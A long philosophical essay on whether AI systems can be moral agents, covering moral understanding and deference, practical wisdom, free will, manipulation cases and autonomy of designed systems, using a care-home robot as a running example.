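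Semler argues that someone could recognise moral reasons, weigh them and act on them by following a rulebook, yet understand none of it. She suggests a moral version of Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for matching symbols. If moral judgement isn't codifiable, nobody could write such a rulebook, but the case still separates responding to moral reasons from understanding them, which usually go together in adults.

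Nobody can fault Omar's conduct as long as he has the whole book. But if someone tore out the page on telephone calls, he would not know whether he may listen in on Mrs Hall's calls, though anyone who knew why he should leave her letters alone could work it out. If the printer had left out the word "not" on the page about letters, he would read hers to the other residents.

### Six abilities

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives an account of what someone like Omar lacks. To understand why an act is wrong, you have to be right that it is wrong and right about what makes it wrong, and you need six abilities. Take the judgement that it is wrong to read Mrs Hall's letters without asking her, and suppose the reason is that she should decide who knows her private business. In suitable circumstances, someone who understands this can

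1. follow the explanation when a colleague gives it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out that reading the letters is wrong, given that they contain private business she hasn't chosen to share;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that it is wrong to listen in on her calls, given that those are private too;
5. give the right reason when told only that reading the letters is wrong, and not, say, that the envelope might tear;
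6. give the right reason in the similar case, when told only that listening in is wrong.

A rulebook that also gave the reason for every rule would help Omar with some of these. He could recite why he shouldn't read the letters, and in an ordinary sense he would know why. Hills thinks that knowing why can still fall short of understanding, because a person may know the reason for one verdict and be unable to judge a slightly different case. Robert Howell objects that knowing why takes abilities too, and Hills answers that it may take fewer of them. For moral agency, whether the agent can apply a reason about letters to telephone calls matters more than whether we call this "knowing why" or "understanding".

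Hills presents moral understanding as an ideal, and people who fall short of an ideal can still be moral agents. Semler makes moral understanding a condition of moral agency, and the misprint case gives her view some support. If Omar could have seen what was wrong with reading out the letters by stopping to think, we would blame him for not doing so. If he could never have seen it, even with patient explanation, it would make more sense to blame whoever let him work from the book.

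This suggests that blame requires only the capacity to understand why an act is wrong, not actual understanding. A man who sees nothing wrong with opening his wife's letters doesn't understand why it is wrong, but we still blame him because he could understand it.

### What an ordinary adult understands

Wallach and Vallor (2020) ask far more of a moral agent than Hills does. In *Moral machines*, they criticise engineers for working with notions such as utility functions and preferences, which have no ethical significance of their own. They argue that people can be sure that very advanced AI is safe only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. In a passage that Semler quotes, they say a moral agent must grasp "the fabric of moral life" as a connected whole, and in a "richly embodied" way.

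Semler doubts that most people understand morality this well, and says that even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views fully coherent. A man might keep his promises, look in on his elderly neighbour and never steal. Yet his views about eating meat might contradict his views about dogs, he might not know whether lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger, and he might usually go by what feels right. He is plainly a moral agent, so if he fails Wallach and Vallor's standard, a moral agent doesn't have to meet it.

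Wallach and Vallor could reply that the man's understanding lies in how he acts, not in his theories. He knows when his neighbour wants company and when she is tired, and he changes the subject before she gets upset. That is a fair reading of "embodied", but it lowers the standard a lot, and many people have such skill in some parts of life and very little in others. Semler keeps one element of their definition, that understanding involves connections among moral reasons and between reasons and actions.

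The abilities Hills requires may be too demanding for ordinary adults as well. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills confuses having it with being able to put it into words. A carer may see at once that laughing at a resident's singing would be cruel, yet barely be able to say why. Sliwa also thinks Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience, which, like empathy, matters to whether a moral agent must be conscious.

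But Sliwa's account has to deal with Omar, who can tell right from wrong in every case as long as he is holding his book. Sliwa would presumably say that the ability isn't his. We could test whether the carer's ability is her own by looking at what else she does. If she doesn't laugh at the singing and, without being told to, stops a colleague from imitating the way another resident walks, she has carried the reason over from one case to another. That is the fourth of Hills's abilities, shown in conduct instead of words. A reasonable minimum for a moral agent would be the ability to do this across a fair range of ordinary cases.

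### Taking someone's word for it

When Omar follows his book, he relies on its author's judgement. Philosophers call this moral deference. Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives an example. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought because the friend is usually reliable. Many people think something is amiss in taking the moral verdict itself on trust, though few would object if Eleanor had asked whether chickens feel pain or had weighed her friend's arguments.

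One explanation is that an act done out of deference lacks moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's act has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that this is right. His motives may be good, but what makes the act right, perhaps that the money belongs to the customer, plays no part in his decision. Hills therefore thinks his act is right but lacks moral worth.

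*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives the Kantian form of the complaint, which is that someone who acts because another person told him to isn't acting from duty. This seems unfair to Hills's shopkeeper, who may care a great deal about doing his duty and have asked only to find out what it was.

Julia Markovits argues that acting on moral testimony can have moral worth. If a doctor recommends a medicine, her word gives the patient a good reason to take it, and a patient who takes it on that basis does the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor responds to what the medicine does, while the patient responds only to what the doctor said, and that Markovits can't easily account for this difference. Perhaps credit comes in degrees, and the shopkeeper who took advice deserves less than the dutiful one but more than the selfish one.

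Huckleberry Finn poses a different problem for Hills. He believes that helping Jim is wrong, so he can't understand, in her sense, why it is right. If Arpaly is correct that he deserves credit for helping, an act can have moral worth without that kind of understanding. But Huck, unlike the shopkeeper who took advice, responds directly to something that makes the act right.

Even if an agent deserves less credit for deferring, deferring may still be the best thing to do. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us at best moral knowledge, not understanding, but denies that relying on it is therefore bad. Hills agrees that some people should do as they are told, because they would go wrong if they judged for themselves. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is bad at spotting the less obvious cases. Jones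 thinks that when the women he knows tell him a man is sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why.

Peter is clearly a moral agent. He relies on other people because he cares about getting things right, he has some idea whom to trust, and he can recognise gross sexism without help. So deferring to others doesn't by itself stop someone from being a moral agent, though it might if deferring were all the agent could do.

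### A machine that can only defer

Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine can only copy what people in its archive did in matching situations, so it depends on their judgement. If its makers had filled it with their own verdicts instead, it would depend on them in the same way. Gudmunsen compares this to deferring to a moral expert, because the machine treats what the person did as settling the matter, regardless of the evidence against it. The people in the archive never meant to advise anyone, but Gudmunsen points out that we can defer to a gesture or a demonstration, and that the other person needn't intend us to.

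The machine may be less like Eleanor than the comparison suggests. Eleanor believes that her friend is right, but Gudmunsen's description doesn't require the machine to have any view about whether the people it copies were right.

Gudmunsen considers three explanations of what is wrong with moral deference and asks whether each counts against the machine. The first is that it is hard to know who is a reliable moral guide. He thinks this doesn't count against the machine, because it is "morally blind" and can rely on people as reasonably as a blind person relies on directions. The second is that someone who defers lacks moral understanding. He thinks the machine has this understanding, because it responds adequately to moral reasons and must therefore understand them. The third, which he takes from Andreas Mogensen, is that the moral beliefs we live by should express who we are. Gudmunsen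 thinks this counts against the machine, because its actions aren't based on any values or capacities of its own.

Gudmunsen is too lenient with the machine on the second point. By the same standard, Omar responds adequately to moral reasons even though he doesn't understand them. When Gudmunsen first defends the machine, he concedes that it might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons for which it acts.

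The machine chooses what to do by matching situations, so the explanations it gives play no part in its choices. It might appear to understand because it copies what people said as well as what they did, and some of them explained themselves. If we altered the explanation in one of the records and left everything else alone, the machine would do exactly what it did before and give a different reason for it. We can therefore see that the machine falls short without settling whether its values are its own, which is a question about any designed system.

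Gudmunsen thinks many real systems also defer. He includes those that a person controls directly, those that learn from a supervisor's feedback and, as a possible borderline case, those that learn from large collections of human writing or behaviour. Direct control is the clearest case. A trained system differs because it no longer has to consult anyone. A surgeon learns from her teachers' corrections, but we don't say she defers to them whenever she operates.

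Whether a trained system still defers to its supervisor depends on what it has learned to do. If it can only guess what the supervisor would have said, it is still deferring, like Omar trying to remember a page. It has begun to judge for itself if it can apply a reason to cases the supervisor never considered, and sometimes find that the supervisor's own verdict doesn't fit that reason.

### Children begin by deferring too

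A three-year-old who knows that she mustn't take her brother's toys may know it only because her father told her. Hills reports wide agreement that children may trust what others tell them about right and wrong. If early deference permanently ruled out moral agency, no human being would ever become a moral agent. The fact that a machine's first moral judgements came from people therefore can't be a decisive objection to its being a moral agent.

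The comparison with children supports the machine's moral agency less than it might seem to, though. We don't treat the three-year-old as a full moral agent, so a machine that resembled her would at most be something that could become one. She does become one, because relying on her father changes what she can do without him. Hills likens moral understanding to know-how, such as being able to swim, which people have to practise and can rarely learn just from being told. The girl calls her bedtime unfair, hears that it isn't, and asks why her brother stays up later. A few years later she may point out, correctly, that her father has broken his own rule. The Moral Decision Machine, by contrast, could make a million decisions without getting any better at handling a situation for which it had no record.

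Parents also tend to give reasons for their verdicts. "Don't hit him, it hurts" contains an explanation that a child can try applying to pinching and pushing, whereas Eleanor's friend gave her only a conclusion. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can acquire moral understanding through testimony. But even if testimony alone can't provide it, testimony combined with practice evidently can, since adults have it. If developers gave a system explanations, let it apply them to new cases and corrected its mistakes, its education would look more like the girl's than like compiling an archive.

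Some differences would remain. The girl already knows what being hurt feels like when her father tells her that hitting hurts, and people disagree about whether she could understand him otherwise. She also goes on learning for the rest of her life, while many AI systems stop learning when their developers release them. The second difference seems less important, because a person who could learn nothing new about morality after forty would still understand what she had learned before.

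### Practical wisdom

Hills calls the virtuous person a moral compass. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects this with Aristotle, who compared such a person to a carpenter's rule because she sees what is true in each situation. Aristotle thought that an agent acts virtuously only if she does what a virtuous person would do, knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and settled character. She also needs the right feelings and practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and decide accordingly.

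Practical wisdom is hard to get from a book. Aristotle remarked that young people can be good at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom, because it takes experience. According to *EudAImonia*, Aristotelian moral learning tends to start with imitating an admirable person instead of learning universal principles, and a virtuous character develops only through repeated activity. Omar does what a virtuous person would do, but not for the same reasons, and he has never had to look closely at a situation to see what it requires.

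Aristotle was describing a virtuous person, however, and most moral agents aren't fully virtuous. Someone who sees that he ought to defend a bullied colleague but keeps quiet out of fear is still a moral agent. If moral agency requires practical wisdom, it must require only that an agent has some of it or could acquire it.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, think that machines can't meet even a modest version of this condition. They argue that a machine only works out the means to a goal that its algorithm has fixed in advance, and never chooses the goal. They also contrast acting from a moral principle with merely complying with it. A politician, for example, may give money to the poor out of kindness or for a photograph. They think this contrast makes no sense for a machine, since it can't act outside its algorithm.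 A cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable but not honest. On their view, a more sophisticated machine still only follows an algorithm, even if the algorithm contains ethical rules.

A functionalist can answer that people don't act outside the workings of their brains either. A kind politician differs from a vain one in what each would do if the photographer left, and we could tell two machines apart in the same way, even if both follow algorithms. So the distinction between acting from a principle and merely complying with it also applies to machines, although a cash machine is too simple to show it.

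The objection about goals is also weaker than it looks, partly for a reason Aristotle gives. He held that we deliberate about how to achieve our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal people. Our ends depend largely on our character, which owes a great deal to how other people brought us up. Much of practical wisdom is seeing what a general end amounts to in a particular case, such as whether being kind to Mrs Hall this afternoon means sitting with her or leaving her in peace. A machine whose goal was as general as kindness would have to work this out too.

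Sison and Redín make a stronger argument when they compare morality with chess. Winning is a limited goal, and an excellent chess player can be a dreadful person, whereas being morally good concerns everything a person does. So a system that judged well only about, say, allocating hospital beds wouldn't have practical wisdom. A functionalist can accept this, because it requires only a much broader ability. Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* proposes a framework based on virtue theory for giving machines moral cognition, but a framework doesn't show that anyone has yet built a machine with practical wisdom.

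*Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which favours good judgement over fixed rules because rules may not cover a situation. The essay points out that virtue ethicists usually recommend virtue to humans at least partly because it helps them flourish, and argues that something without consciousness can't flourish. This removes one reason for a machine to be virtuous, but other people still have reasons to want it to be. Mrs Hall benefits if whoever looks after her understands why her letters are private, whether or not understanding it makes the carer's own life go better.

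An Aristotelian might still insist that practical wisdom is knowledge of how to live well, and that a being with no life of its own to live well couldn't have it. But a good carer mostly needs to understand what makes Mrs Hall's life go well, and what Mrs Hall wants may be very different from what her carer wants.

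## Autonomy in a system whose values were designed

Suppose the care home replaces Omar with a robot for the night shift. When two residents call at once, the robot works out who needs help more and goes to that person first. It understands as well as any carer why Mrs Hall's letters are private. But its makers chose to have it care about the residents, and with a quick update they could make it care about the heating bill instead. This makes it natural to doubt that its actions are really its own.

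Engineers would call the night robot autonomous because nobody is steering it. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, that an agent governs itself. Gudmunsen points out that self-driving cars are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, since they don't choose their destinations or the rules of the road. To be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, the robot would have to govern itself by values that somebody else gave it.

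### Three conditions for free will

List thinks an agent has free will if it meets three conditions:

- intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it;
- causal control: those states make the difference to what it does.

An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not. We can grant that the robot meets the first condition. At two in the morning, it believes that Mr Lee has fallen and that Mrs Hall wants a glass of water, and it wants both of them to be well.

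The second condition seems to rule out any machine that runs a deterministic program, in which the complete state at one moment fixes the next. If the state of the robot's circuits at two o'clock leads to Mr Lee's room, the robot could not have gone anywhere else. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism, and some of them reach that view by dropping the second condition. List keeps it and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

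The exact state of the robot's circuits, *m*, produces a coarser state of beliefs and goals, *M*, in which the robot knows that two people are calling but hasn't yet compared their needs. Given *m*, the program allows only one act. But many other circuit states would also have produced *M*. Some of those lead to Mr Lee's room and others to Mrs Hall's, so given only *M*, either act is possible. List thinks that the level of *M* is the relevant one for free will because choices belong to agents, and we don't find agents among circuits any more than among neurons.

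One might object that the extra possibilities only reflect our ignorance of the circuits. A rough description of a roulette spin also leaves open whether the ball lands on red or black, but the ball may obey deterministic laws and doesn't choose where to land. List can agree, because the ball has no beliefs or goals and so fails the other conditions. This won't satisfy someone who thinks freedom requires the exact state of the world to leave the future open. But that view would also deny freedom to people if their brains turned out to be deterministic, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently.

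List would ascribe free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. Some optimising devices fail this test. We can explain a simple chess computer, for example, equally well as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next, without mentioning options or goals. The night robot plausibly passes, because its makers could explain little of a night's work by examining its circuits.

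To have causal control, the robot must pass two tests. First, it would not have gone to Mr Lee if it hadn't intended to. Second, with the same intention, it would still have gone in slightly different circumstances, such as with the corridor lights off. The robot's exact circuit state does worse than its intention on the first test, because a slightly different state could have produced the same intention and taken the robot to the same room. If a technician had been steering the robot by remote control, its intentions would have made no difference, so it would not have had causal control.

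The night robot therefore seems to have free will in List's sense. The Debrief reports that Frank Martela reached the same conclusion about two AI agents, one that plays Minecraft and one called Spitenik. Sven Nyholm objects that people start and supervise what such machines do, so we should think of humans and robots as acting together. List answers that a system that waits for a prompt may still make choices once active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent once it wakes. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and deals with threats nobody defined in advance.

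A robot that could never bring itself to leave a fallen resident would resemble Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett took this as a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The same may be true of a robot that always helps because it cares about the residents, but it isn't true of a robot with a switch that locks its wheels whenever it turns away from someone on the floor.

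List doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. His conditions also leave out where an agent's goals came from. If a thief hacked the robot so that it wanted the residents' jewellery, it could plan its rounds to pass their dressing tables, choose between a ring and a necklace, and take the ring because it meant to. It would meet the three conditions as well as it did before the hack.

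List deliberately leaves history out, because a judge who required people to have controlled everything that formed their character could never convict anyone. But we can object to some histories without requiring complete control, and a judge would certainly want to know about the thief. Honest developers also shape a system's goals. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela remarks that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave.

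### Who supplied the rules

A mousetrap deserves no praise for catching a mouse, because people supplied the rule it follows, which is to snap shut when something presses the trigger. Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, extends this reasoning to much more sophisticated machines. The rules of a system S can be traced to whatever supplied them, S′, the rules of S′ to whatever supplied those, and so on. If every such chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, S is not a moral agent and deserves neither praise nor blame.

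According to Hew, learning doesn't end a system's dependence on people for its rules. The night robot may have learned for itself which calls are urgent, but it did so with a fixed learning program that engineers wrote. Evolutionary computing, which generates variations of programs and discards the worst, fails for the same reason, since people specify how the programs vary and which survive. A system could escape this dependence only if it rewrote the mechanisms that supply its rules, so that the chain formed a loop and never ended in an outside human. Hew didn't call this impossible, but thought it was beyond the technology then in sight.

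An adult's rules also came largely from other people. Hew replies that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules, so tracing where they came from leads back to her at the first step. She does revise what her parents taught her, but with a capacity for learning and reflection that she didn't supply. If that is enough for autonomy, a robot that revises its rules with a built-in learning program seems to qualify too. If it isn't, she would have to have created the capacity herself, which leads back to Galen Strawson's demand that responsible people must have made themselves.

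Hew could say instead that the adult's capacities came partly from evolution, so outside humans didn't supply everything. But then the robot fails because people made it, not because it has less power over its own rules. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble an exact copy of the robot, no human would have supplied the copy's rules. Hew's criterion therefore wouldn't rule it out, even though it would behave exactly like the original. This is a strange result unless there is something special about getting one's values from another agent.

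### Plum, Ernie and Beth

Philosophers have used stories about manipulated people to examine this question. In the best-known set, by Derk Pereboom, Plum kills White for selfish reasons. The cases differ in what makes Plum reason selfishly.

1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain as an adult, and this leads him to decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, intending that he would one day make this decision.
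3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody interfered with him, but the world is deterministic and ordinary causes made him reason this way.

In each case Plum acts on his own desires, feels no irresistible urge, and can usually adjust his actions to moral reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. It shouldn't matter, for instance, whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that neither is anyone else if determinism is true. Murray and Lombrozo present a shorter version, in which the "manipulator" is the ordinary causes inside your own head.

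Pereboom's second case resembles the design of a machine, and his third is a harsh upbringing. If he is right that they don't differ in any way that matters, a designed machine may be no less responsible than a person raised that way. That could mean both are responsible or neither is.

In Alfred Mele's zygote case, the designer is as powerful as possible. Diana knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, and she assembles a zygote atom by atom. She has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will deliberate rationally and decide to do exactly what she wants. Ernie is thoughtful and self-controlled, yet many people feel that he isn't free.

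Ernie can question his values, resist temptation and listen to criticism exactly as well as a man who began as an identical zygote, conceived in the usual way, and who has lived an identical life. If that man were to blame for a murder and Ernie were not, evidence about how someone was conceived could excuse a murder, even though we would learn nothing from it about the murderer's mind. People may feel uncomfortable blaming Ernie because they notice that Diana is to blame as well.

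Mele's other famous case is harder to dismiss. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth enjoys a more varied life, until the dean has scientists secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for work but fully endorses it. Harry Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on the kind of person someone is, not on how she came to be that way. On his view, Beth would be as responsible as Ann, which most people find hard to accept.

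One explanation is that the scientists bypassed Beth's capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of "bypassing" views, on which acquiring attitudes in a way that bypasses a person's control over her mental life undermines her responsibility. Beth already had values and could have considered whether to change them. When Diana assembled Ernie, there was nobody whose control she could bypass, and the same is true of an ordinary baby.

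On this view, makers who build a robot that cares about its residents act like Diana, and a thief who later hacks it to steal their jewellery acts like the dean. The values the robot started with could then be its own, but the ones the thief gave it would not be. Training can also resemble an upbringing in a way that Diana's method does not, because a system could help to form its own values if its makers let it dispute what they taught.

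### Evolution as a way out

Gudmunsen doesn't accept that Ernie is autonomous, and thinks nearly all artificial agents have the same problem as Ernie. A moral agent must be autonomous and respond to moral reasons. Artificial systems that defer to people, such as the Moral Decision Machine, may respond to moral reasons without being autonomous. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä seem to go further and hold that no designed robot can be responsible, because programming its character is too much like manipulation. Gudmunsen thinks this is true of every existing designed system, but not of every possible one.

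On Gudmunsen's own condition, an agent isn't autonomous over an act if another agent's action is the act's "causal source". This term, from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, means the earlier cause with the strongest and most stable connection to the act across different circumstances. When you go home after work, the source is normally your decision, since if you had decided to go to the cinema, you would have gone there instead. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper's action.

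On this account, upbringing doesn't usually take away a child's autonomy. Parents may be the source of some of her habits and tastes, but usually not of most of what she goes on to do. She also has evolved desires that her parents didn't choose, such as a liking for sugar and salt, and these make it harder for anyone else to become the source of her acts. A child whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth may not be autonomous. According to Gudmunsen, machines lack the protection that evolved desires give a child, because even the limits on what machines can do come from their designers.

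But the night robot's visit to Mr Lee depended on its own judgement as well as the values its makers gave it. It might have stayed in its charging station if they had given it different values. Even with the same values, it would have gone to Mrs Hall if it had judged that she was in greater danger. The room it enters varies from night to night with its judgement, while what its makers did stays the same. Its makers seem to be the source of its general concern for the residents, much as parents can be the source of a child's kindness, but the robot seems to be the source of this particular visit. Diana, by contrast, foresaw and arranged what Ernie would do. Gudmunsen's argument is therefore more convincing for a machine with one narrow function than for one that often has to work out what its general values require.

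It is also unclear why only agents should be able to undermine autonomy. Mele imagines that Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her values exactly as the scientists did. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth would be autonomous, and compares her to people whose circumstances are a matter of luck, such as those born in Nazi Germany. But being born somewhere doesn't replace values that one already has. Beth has no say in losing hers, whether the change is caused by an electrical field or by the dean, so her autonomy seems to depend on what happened to her and not on who did it.

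Gudmunsen proposes to avoid this problem by letting artificial organisms evolve. If they competed and reproduced with very little interference, natural selection would be the source of their behavior. Hew would object that people still specify the variation and selection, and Gudmunsen grants that existing evolutionary methods probably give the designer too much control.

Getting such organisms to respond to moral reasons would be harder still. Gudmunsen expects simple helpful behaviour like that of bees to evolve easily, and social skills like those of chimpanzees less easily. Moral concepts would be the hardest, since they have probably evolved only once on Earth. Designers could supply the concepts themselves, but Gudmunsen acknowledges that this might interfere with the organisms' autonomy, which was the original problem. Organisms also do not consent to the values they evolve. On Gudmunsen's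 account, an organism could be autonomous if selection had made it ruthless, but might not be if its makers had taught it to question its own values.

### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an act to be the agent's own. They think she can make it her own, whatever caused it, by taking responsibility for mechanisms of that kind, which involves three things:

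- she sees herself as the source of what she does, in that her choices have effects in the world;
- she accepts that other people can fairly feel gratitude or resentment towards her because of it;
- she believes these things because of her evidence, and not because someone implanted the beliefs.

She doesn't have to do this again for every act. A child who grows up among people who thank her, scold her and expect better of her gradually comes to see her ordinary deliberation as something she can answer for. Fischer uses this condition to distinguish the first two Plum cases, as Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. In the first case, the neuroscientists intervene directly and the mechanism isn't Plum's own. In the second, they designed him at the beginning of his life, which Fischer thinks doesn't by itself stop the mechanism from being his.

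Fischer and Ravizza accept that, under this condition, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody ever deserves blame avoids responsibility, because he no longer sees himself as a fair target for blame. It is hard to believe that an embezzler could avoid responsibility by coming to the same conclusion. Perhaps taking responsibility is how people normally come to own their mechanisms, and they can't later undo it just by changing their minds.

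The first part of the condition requires the night robot to connect what happened with its own choice. Suppose it misjudges two calls one night and goes to Mrs Hall first. It would have to understand that Mr Lee lay on the floor for twenty minutes because of its decision, not merely record a delay. The second part requires it to treat an answer to his daughter's complaint as something it owes her. It might explain its reasons, admit that they were poor and weigh calls differently from then on.

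The third part is the hardest to establish, because developers could train the robot to say that it takes full responsibility whenever anyone complains. We could test for this by also blaming it for a delay caused by a power cut and for another robot's theft. If it apologises for everything in the same way, it has no view about what it is answerable for. If it accepts only the complaint about Mr Lee, can explain why, and would accept blame for the delay if it learned that it had tripped the fuse, it is doing much of what we expect of an adult.

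Part of a person's evidence that others can fairly blame her is that they do blame her. If the people who work with a robot only ever file fault reports about it, the robot has little reason to believe that it is open to resentment. Pretending to blame it wouldn't help, because pretence isn't good evidence for that belief. So a machine might be unable to take responsibility, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, until some people were willing to hold it responsible sincerely.

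### Revising what one was given

Formosa and colleagues set a higher standard than Fischer and Ravizza do. A fully autonomous agent's values must be its own, and not the result of manipulation or oppression. It must be able to reflect critically on those values and set its own ends, and it needs attitudes such as self-respect. It also needs a reasonable range of options. Joseph Raz gives the example of a man who lacks this because he is stuck in a pit and can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later.

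Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems fail this standard because training, data and feedback impose values on them that they can't critically revise. They compare these systems to people formed by oppressive socialisation.

But people can fall short of full autonomy and still be moral agents. A woman who grew up believing that she must always obey her husband may not be fully autonomous, but we would still blame her for poisoning a neighbour's dog on a whim. If a second man fell into Raz's pit, it would be right for the first to share the water with him and wrong to hit him. The inability to revise one's values is more serious, because it would make other people's influence permanent.

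Revision is also central for Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, who distinguishes an AI's own ethics from principles that people have merely imposed on it. A system would have its own ethics if it combined three capacities:

- moral reasoning: it can derive the principles it ought to follow, as well as apply ones it has been given;
- moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to those principles;
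- moral reflection: it examines its principles and revises them when it finds that they conflict.

Lu argues that a pattern of moral behaviour belongs to an agent only if the agent can attribute it to itself and revise it. Learning from rewards isn't enough. A military drone that learns in simulation to spare medics because it loses points for killing them hasn't revised a moral view. Lu thinks current language models fall short too, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow.

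Lu suggests, by analogy with game-playing machines, that a machine might have its own ethics if it developed principles nobody had supplied, handled new cases in new ways and taught people something about morality. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its success to brute-force search and human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, found strategies that professionals then began to study, and people were readier to say that it understood its game.

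The analogy with AlphaGo works better for means than for ends. AlphaGo's designers gave it the goal of winning, and the result of a game shows whether an unfamiliar move was good. We have no such test for moral principles. If a machine claimed that promises are binding only on weekdays, the idea would be original, but we would suspect a fault. We would want to hear the machine's reasons and see whether it kept the principle after considering objections.

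Deriving one's own principles is also more than most adults do. They inherit nearly all of their moral views and amend a few, often because a friend points out that two of them conflict. A machine that kept most of what its makers had taught it, but gave up one rule because it saw that the rule was unfair, would have done as much as these adults do. Lu leaves open whether having one's own ethics in this sense is enough for moral responsibility or whether responsibility also requires consciousness.

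### Values that others can rewrite

The robot's makers can also revise its values, far more easily than anyone can revise an adult's. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think this disqualifies digital systems as moral agents. Organisations hold people to account partly through penalties, which work because people are permanently averse to losing their freedom, health or standing. Developers can easily make a system respond to penalties and just as easily undo that change. Operators and intruders can change the system too, or delete its memory of being penalised. Someone could remove even a fear of deletion.

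Schmitz and Bryson give a good reason not to rely on punishing the night robot, but they don't show that it wasn't the source of what it did last night. Nora's decision to keep the wallet was still hers, although the surgeon's device could have changed it. People can be altered too. If someone invented a pill that removed all fear of prison, people who hadn't taken it would still be moral agents, and so, presumably, would many who had.

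But if the makers use their power to check the robot's conclusions every morning and rewrite its values whenever they dislike one, it will end up valuing whatever they approve of, however carefully it reflects. They are then like the kidnapper who takes you home whatever you decide, and Gudmunsen would be right to call them the source of the robot's acts. Frequent rewriting also makes it hard for the robot to answer for anything. If an update on Wednesday changes what it cares about, then when it apologises to Mr Lee on Thursday, it may have none of the concerns it had when it left him on the floor.

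It also matters how the makers change the robot. They might explain why it should have gone to Mr Lee first and let it raise objections, as a parent or a manager would, or they might edit its values directly, as the dean's scientists edited Beth's. They have a good reason to keep the ability to edit its values while they can't tell whether those values are sound, and using it once needn't deprive the robot of autonomy permanently. After some years of working hard and answering for the results, Beth could presumably take responsibility for her new way of deciding, and it would become her own. The robot might do the same if its makers left it alone for long enough.

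## Consciousness and moral feeling

When Mr Lee's daughter complains that the night robot left her father on the floor, the robot might explain its decision, admit that it weighed the two calls badly and do better the following night, all without feeling anything. According to Gudmunsen, the standard view in the debate about artificial moral agents is that such a robot would not be a moral agent, because a moral agent has to be conscious. Semler disagrees. She imagines engineers who can give a robot many sophisticated capacities but not consciousness, and argues that they could still build a moral agent.

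### Two kinds of consciousness

Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a burnt hand hurts. It is access conscious if the information in it is available for reasoning, memory and action, whether or not being in that state feels like anything. If the robot uses the fact that Mr Lee has fallen to choose a route, warn the day staff and answer his daughter, it has access to that fact in Block's sense. Semler takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness, since an agent can hardly respond to a reason it can't use. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, and often about the narrower capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which philosophers call sentience.

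A moral agent might have to be conscious even if it need not act consciously every time. Someone who jumps in after a drowning child without thinking, or a driver who brakes without noticing, may still do the right thing, but both are conscious at other times. According to Semler, Maureen Sie thinks that a moral agent must be conscious but doesn't need conscious control over each moral act. Semler goes further, arguing that a being that never felt anything could be a moral agent.

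To isolate the role of experience, philosophers imagine zombies, exact physical copies of human beings that have no experiences. A zombie that touched a hot stove would scream and snatch its hand away but feel no pain. Zombies are best known from an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The argument is that if a perfect physical copy of a person could lack experience, then experience must be something more than the body. For questions about moral agency, a functional copy without experience is enough, such as a robot that takes in information, reasons and acts just as a person would.

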